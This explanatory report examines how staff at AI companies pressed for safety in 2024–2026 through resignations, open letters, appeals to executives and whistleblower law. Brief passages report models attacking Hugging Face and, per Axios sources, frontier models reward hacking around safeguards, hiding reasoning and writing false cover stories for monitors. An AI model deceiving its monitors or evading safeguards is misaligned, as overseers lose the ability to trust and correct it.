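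In an interview carried by WBOI, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), Robinson said that releasing models and learning from the results had worked well for chatbots. He argued that agents that act in the world need redundancy like that of airports and nuclear power stations, so that one tired person's mistake can't cause a disaster. The on-call staff who let the June test continue at OpenAI are a good example of what he meant.

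Robinson's complaint is similar to the one Leike made more than two years earlier. They could both be wrong, but they had different jobs and saw different periods, so their agreement is fairly good evidence that the new committee and the revised framework had not changed how launches felt to the people preparing them.

Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic, quit around late August and explained why three months later. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), he argues that Anthropic's good intentions can lead it astray. If employees believe their company is the most responsible, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and each compromise that keeps it ahead becomes easier to justify. They also have a reason to think badly of competitors, because the case for racing weakens if competitors can be trusted.

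Zarkesh credits Anthropic with making sacrifices in 2026, such as delaying a pretraining run and moving many capabilities researchers to safety, but he doesn't claim his departure caused any of them. His letter is most useful as a first-hand account of how leaving changed his mind. He had doubts while he worked there, but says he didn't see the extent of his motivated reasoning until he had left and talked to hundreds of people outside the company.

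### Whether worried staff should stay

Coxon asked researchers whether they should put their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions". Although he had just resigned, he was asking them to speak up as much as to leave. Two days later, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, acknowledged that people at AI companies might be wondering whether to leave, and encouraged those who remained to ask how to use their "leverage in staying".

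Much of the disagreement over resigning is about who would do the job instead. People who advise staying assume that a less worried person would take over or that the work would stop. Buck Shlegeris, who argues for having even ten concerned people on the inside, is among them. OpenAI's record supports this assumption, since the company dissolved Superalignment when its leaders left and broke up Brundage's team when he left. But they may have left because they could see that their teams had no future.

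For a pretraining researcher such as Coxon, the same reasoning favours leaving. Anthropic can probably hire another capable person for his old job, so his departure barely slows the company, but it also removes very little safety expertise. He gave up less influence over safety than Robinson did and gained a much larger audience.

Access is a stronger reason to stay. An employee can test unreleased models and correct a bad plan before it becomes public, while a former employee's knowledge soon goes out of date. If Shlegeris is right that inside information puts someone like him about two and a half months ahead, much of what Coxon knew in early September would have been old by late November. Outdated knowledge matters less for an argument like Zarkesh's, which is about motives and culture.

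Leike couldn't get enough processors at OpenAI, even though he had a famous team and a public promise of computing power. Salib argued in 2024 that OpenAI was perhaps the best place in the world to do safety work, so experts would leave only if it had clearly abandoned its commitment to that work. That goes too far, because Leike could do similar research at Anthropic within weeks. His move shows that he expected to get more done there, which reflects badly on OpenAI but doesn't show that it had abandoned its commitment.

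Shlegeris has talked to many people who left AI companies over safety. His impression is that most left because they found the work unpleasant and thought their research would go better elsewhere, not in protest, and that most never criticised their old employer directly. If he is right, the famous resignations are not typical. When someone leaves quietly, the company loses a likely objector, as Hirschman described, but faces no public pressure.

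Resigning publicly can make a researcher more credible, because people tend to believe someone who has given up a salary and shares. A former employee also no longer needs a manager's permission to publish. But Hubinger and Marks made some of September's most striking statements while still employed at Anthropic, which made those statements harder to dismiss as the complaints of people with a grudge. Where a company tolerates such candour, a researcher can have public credibility without giving up access.

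Staff who openly criticize their company can't be sure how long it will tolerate this. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes a post in which Tomek Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI fired him and two other researchers soon afterwards. The company's statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), referred to a breach of trust beyond what the three described in their letter. OpenAI has not published the evidence, so colleagues deciding whether to stay and object have to guess how much protection they have.

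A safety researcher whose advice still changes tests, safeguards or training runs probably does more good by staying, because those changes are hard to make from outside. The case for leaving is stronger once managers have refused the same request several times, as they reportedly did with Superalignment. Someone who leaves then will have more effect if outsiders can check the complaint. OpenAI gave way in about a week in its dispute with Kokotajlo, which was about a document that a reporter could read. Leike's complaint was about processor allocations that only OpenAI could see, and the company never published them.

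## Letters and organised pressure by staff

A large group of staff asking for a delay is harder to ignore than one researcher, whom a manager can refuse and replace. Suppose 20 people run the tests that a company needs before a release. If one resigns, the other 19 can cover her work and the launch may slip by a day, but if 12 resign, it may slip by months, because few people elsewhere know how to do the job. Acting together also gives staff some protection against retaliation, since firing all 12 would delay the launch as much as their resignations would.

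Staff letters are hard to start. Each of 20 employees may be willing to sign if 11 others do, yet nobody signs because nobody knows what the others think. A private group chat or a petition lets people see how many others would join them before they take a risk.

### How much bargaining power researchers have

Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 commentary by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, argues that technical staff at AI companies may be the most powerful workforce in modern history because their skills are scarce. An accomplished technologist had told the author that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, and standout researchers received pay packages of $5 million or more a year. A company can't quickly train replacements for people whose doctorates took years.

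Threatening to leave gives safety researchers less leverage than it gives the people who make models more capable. OpenAI reportedly lost nearly half its AGI safety staff in 2024 and kept releasing models. Losing half its pretraining staff would have caused it much more trouble. Safety researchers therefore need colleagues from other teams to join them if a threat to leave is to stop much work.

Brookings concedes that leaders control the training budgets, that perhaps no employee could stop a release alone, and that others will replace those who resign. Staff skills may also be becoming less scarce. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). People still direct that work, but the more research the models take over, the less a walkout will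 interrupt. Staff who want a say in how far automation goes would do better to use their bargaining power early.

### The threat that brought Altman back

In November 2023, OpenAI's employees showed how strong a collective threat can be. On November 17, the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors reinstated Altman and Greg Brockman and then resigned. By November 22, Altman had a deal to return, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

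Ilya Sutskever was the only signatory with formal authority over who ran the company. As a director, he had voted to remove Altman, and he then signed the letter. Microsoft and other investors were also pressing for Altman's return, so it was not due to the staff alone. But Microsoft's offer threatened the board only because the employees seemed ready to accept it. The directors had the legal right to choose the chief executive, but they risked losing most of the company's staff if they did not reinstate Altman.

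The episode gives reason to doubt that staff power will make AI companies more careful, because employees used it to defeat a board whose duty was to put OpenAI's mission ahead of its profits. According to their letter, the directors had told executives that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with that mission. The signatories treated this as proof that the board was unfit. Many of them probably trusted Altman, and the board had explained his firing badly. They also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging for employees to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion and the firing put the sale in doubt.

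The employees who threatened to leave in 2023 had another job waiting, a single demand that the board could meet quickly, and shares that would probably be worth more if they won. Staff who threatened to leave to make their company more cautious would lack most of these advantages. If they demanded a three-month delay to a launch, for example, the delay might lower the value of their shares, and the competitor that hired them might be in just as much of a hurry.

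### Pacing the Frontier

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of competing AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They wrote that society might need more time, but that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone.

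The signatories' only request was that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask any company to slow down, and they left open what the tools would be. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that some experts suggested something like nuclear arms control, with limits on everyone and a way to verify compliance.

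#### Who signed

The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of its other founders. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, and Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed too. Many well-known safety researchers also signed, including Jan Leike and Evan Hubinger at Anthropic, Boaz Barak at OpenAI, and Neel Nanda and Rohin Shah at Google. Jacob Coxon signed six weeks before he resigned from Anthropic.

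*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a plain-text copy of the list from the first day, records 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The list includes recruiters and salespeople, so it isn't a count of worried researchers. The total later reached 1,324, according to Willison.

Andrew Trask compared that evening's signatures with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reproduces his figures:

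| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These numbers are rough, but more than 90% of OpenAI's staff signed the 2023 letter threatening to leave, while about 3% signed this one, which made no threat. Many people may not have seen it before the first evening. The organisers also seem to have concentrated on senior people, as thezvi points out, and a chief scientist's name carries more weight in Washington than the names of another hundred engineers.

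The signatories wanted different things. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. He signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, by then chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government.

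The wording allowed all of them to sign. thezvi admired this and thought the organisers had included about as much content as such a broad group would accept. Because of that breadth, executives could also agree to the letter without immediately changing anything at work.

#### Whether it pressed the leaders

Anthropic's employees were hardly forcing this view on Amodei, because the company's leaders already held it. In June the company had argued that the world would benefit from an "option to slow or temporarily pause" dangerous AI work (quoted in Metz and Ghaffary, *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*). Amodei signed the letter, and Anthropic endorsed it the same day, citing its own earlier research.

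OpenAI also endorsed the letter, but its endorsement is harder to interpret. The company put the need to pace development "at some point in the future", according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. Axios reports that Altman told reporters the next day that he had discussed that need with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language. Employees may have brought a draft to management and won its support, management may have made sure that the text committed OpenAI to nothing inconvenient, or both. An early draft with the company's edits would show which mattered more.

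Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, also helped to organise the letter, so it wasn't purely the work of staff. Metz and Ghaffary also quoted Google's response, which was that it was "committed to developing AI safely and securely". Google did not endorse the letter in that response, although its executives Anca Dragan and Jasjeet Sekhon had signed it. The letter had the most room to change a leader's position at Google, but the response showed no sign that it did.

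Endorsement also committed companies to little because the request was addressed to someone else. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that in September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause", arguing that China wouldn't. It also quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator, complaining that technology companies say one thing and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. A company that endorses a future international system while opposing an audit in Massachusetts is at least choosing the less immediate constraint.

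The letter probably had more effect on the staff themselves. Schulman wrote that it helped to establish "common knowledge", meaning that people share a worry and know that others share it. An engineer at Anthropic who had thought she was unusually worried could now see more than 500 colleagues on the list, with her chief executive near the top. That made it safer to speak, and many people did so six weeks later.

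### September's appeals to executives

After Coxon's resignation on September 8, staff at several companies urged top executives to pause development until better safeguards existed. The Irish Times, which carried a New York Times report on this, attributes the account to six of the dozen employees interviewed. Employees had been meeting since the Hugging Face attack and had talked in office channels, in encrypted chats and at private dinners. Some joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed.

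Some staff wanted a lasting organisation. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin announced on September 10, aims to win stronger safeguards and help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". This aim is more demanding than the July letter's because it is directed at employers. Such a group could have helped OpenAI's Superalignment team, whose leaders had to argue alone about the computing power the company had promised them. But press coverage of the coalition does not give its size or an example of a commitment it has enforced.

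Brookings had suggested going further by giving staff an elected representative on the board or a works council, a body of employees that executives must consult. Either would turn some informal influence into formal rights. But a staff representative on the board in November 2023 would presumably have voted to keep Altman.

#### What the executives offered

Altman told a company-wide meeting that week that OpenAI could slow its development, perhaps together with several other laboratories, though some might not agree. The Business Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026) carries Bloomberg's account, which relies on several unnamed people. According to The Irish Times, Altman also hoped voluntary slowdowns would become normal until there were recognised safety standards.

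Pachocki had published almost the same hope on September 6, two days before Coxon resigned, when he wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Altman was therefore repeating his chief scientist's position. Staff pressure may explain why he said it to the whole company that week, but it is a poor explanation for the idea itself.

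Workers had asked executives for a pause, and Amodei politely refused one in an essay published on September 12, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, but that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026), a blog post that mocks the alarm about AI.

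Amodei made one commitment that outsiders could check. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic would voluntarily admit outside evaluators, and that Altman pledged to match this. By November, OpenAI had introduced four organisations that examine its models on site. This is the most concrete result of that week. The executives acted after employees wrote to them, but they chose this measure themselves, and no account shows that employees had asked for it.

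### The November dispute over unreleased models

By November the debate had shifted from the pace of the whole industry to particular models at Anthropic and OpenAI. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on November 24. The sources said that both companies had models far more powerful than anything they had released, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely.

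The sources gave two technical reasons. More capable models are better at reward hacking, which can include getting around safeguards. The most advanced models had also sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a false "cover story" for the people and systems monitoring them. If that is right, the companies were losing one of their main ways of checking whether they had fixed the reward hacking.

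Staff disagreed about what to do. Some proposed that the company stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally, while selling narrower products built with their help. Others wanted to stop training new models altogether. Some thought the problems could be solved. Several employees said that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and people with direct knowledge feared that their leaders would choose profit.

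An Anthropic spokesperson answered that withholding a model from the public doesn't by itself make it safe, and that Anthropic might accept delays even if they were expensive. The first point is a good reply to the proposal to keep models for internal use only. Withholding a model keeps it from criminals, but OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face from inside the company, and one of them was never meant for release. Internal use also leaves outsiders less to examine. It might increase the pressure to race, since a company could use the withheld model to build the next one.

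OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company said it would stop training or permanently withhold a particular model.

The article is good evidence of a serious dispute, but not of how many people were on each side. The two companies had around 16,000 employees between them by Trask's figures, and Mills also spoke to people outside them. It is also too early to credit the dissenters with any change. OpenAI dropped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra two months before the article appeared, and Pachocki proposed common limits across the industry two days before it. Staff arguments may have contributed to either decision, but publicity from the article could not have.

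Members of Congress reacted quickly. Representative Greg Casar said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to wait until the next year, according to IBTimes UK. If employees testify, their evidence could reach people with formal authority over the companies, which a petition to an executive cannot do.

### What limits staff pressure

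#### Competition

A company whose staff persuade it to slow down may lose ground to one whose staff don't. In a small example, two companies each choose whether to slow down or race, and the numbers are how much each outcome is worth to each company.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

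Axios saw a prisoner's dilemma in the July letter. In a two-company example, each company is 1 point better off by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 1 point each, although they would have got 3 each if neither had raced.

If enough employees would quit a racing company to lower its payoff from racing by 2, A does better to slow down whatever B does. If B slows, A gets 3 from slowing and 2 from racing. If B races, A gets 0 from slowing and −1 from racing. But if only A's staff threaten to quit, A slows and B races, so the employees who cared most give the lead to a company whose staff cared less. Staff at both companies need to make the same threat, which is a good reason to organise across the industry. According to thezvi, xAI was conspicuously missing from the July letter.

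The example assumes that executives believe the threat. It also leaves out companies in China, whose employees an American coalition is unlikely to recruit.

#### Antitrust law

US antitrust law limits companies' freedom to agree on a way out of this dilemma. It restricts agreements between competitors that reduce competition, and a joint slowdown would be an agreement to release better products later. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter safety cooperation even when it is demonstrably beneficial.

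Two people told the New York Times that Anthropic and OpenAI feared in September that a joint slowdown could break competition law. OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether one would be lawful, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development*. The legal risk helps explain why the July signatories addressed the government, which could authorise or require a slowdown that the companies may not be able to arrange among themselves. It also gives executives a respectable reason to agree with worried staff without acting, even though a company can slow down alone without that risk.

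#### Shares and stock listings

AI researchers get much of their pay in shares that they receive only if they stay. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What if AI safety employees unionised* struggled to imagine a large fraction of employees giving up such shares. Executives also know how much each employee would lose by carrying out a threat to leave.

Once a stock listing lets employees sell their shares, the rich ones can afford to leave. But until they sell, they can watch the price react to bad news. Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price for the first time on the morning Axios published its November report, according to IBTimes UK. The timing doesn't prove that the report caused the fall, but an employee with most of her savings in the company might still think about that before speaking to a reporter.

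#### Disagreement among staff

Worried employees in 2026 wanted many different things, unlike OpenAI's employees in 2023, who wanted Sam Altman reinstated. Suppose 60 people in a team of 100 are alarmed, but 20 want to stop training, 25 want to withhold the next model and 15 want an outside audit. No demand has the support of more than a quarter of the team, and management can divide the rest by offering the audit. The July letter avoided this problem by asking for something that nearly everyone could accept, so it couldn't settle any of the disputes that broke out in November.

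### Legal protection for people who speak up

Whistleblower laws mostly protect a person who reports something to an authority, and they offer much less protection to a group that wants to bargain. US labour law protects some collective action by ordinary employees over their working conditions, but whether to release a model may not count as a working condition.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, contains the most specific protection for staff at frontier AI companies. A developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting a violation of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give whoever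 uses it monthly updates. If the employee shows that the report contributed to her punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

The gaps are considerable:

- The special protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A pretraining researcher like Coxon would probably fall outside it, though an older California law protects employees generally when they report suspected lawbreaking.
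- A catastrophic risk means one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An employee worried about a rushed test may have trouble connecting it to harm on that scale.
- Newspapers and outside evaluators aren't on the list of recipients. Tomek Korbak said that his managers at OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR. If so, this part of SB 53 would not have protected those conversations, whatever the merits of his dismissal.

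Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered reports of AI Act violations. It protects contractors, former employees and job applicants as well as current employees. It also protects some public disclosures, such as those made after the authorities have failed to act on a report in time, or by someone with good reason to believe that the public is in imminent danger. The European Commission's AI Office accepts anonymous reports.

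But the EU directive covers only breaches of the law, so a researcher who thinks a model is too dangerous to train has nothing to report under it if the company is following every rule. It is also unclear how much the directive would help someone who works in San Francisco for an American employer, even if the model is sold in Paris. Many of Google DeepMind's researchers work in London, where neither SB 53 nor the directive is local law.
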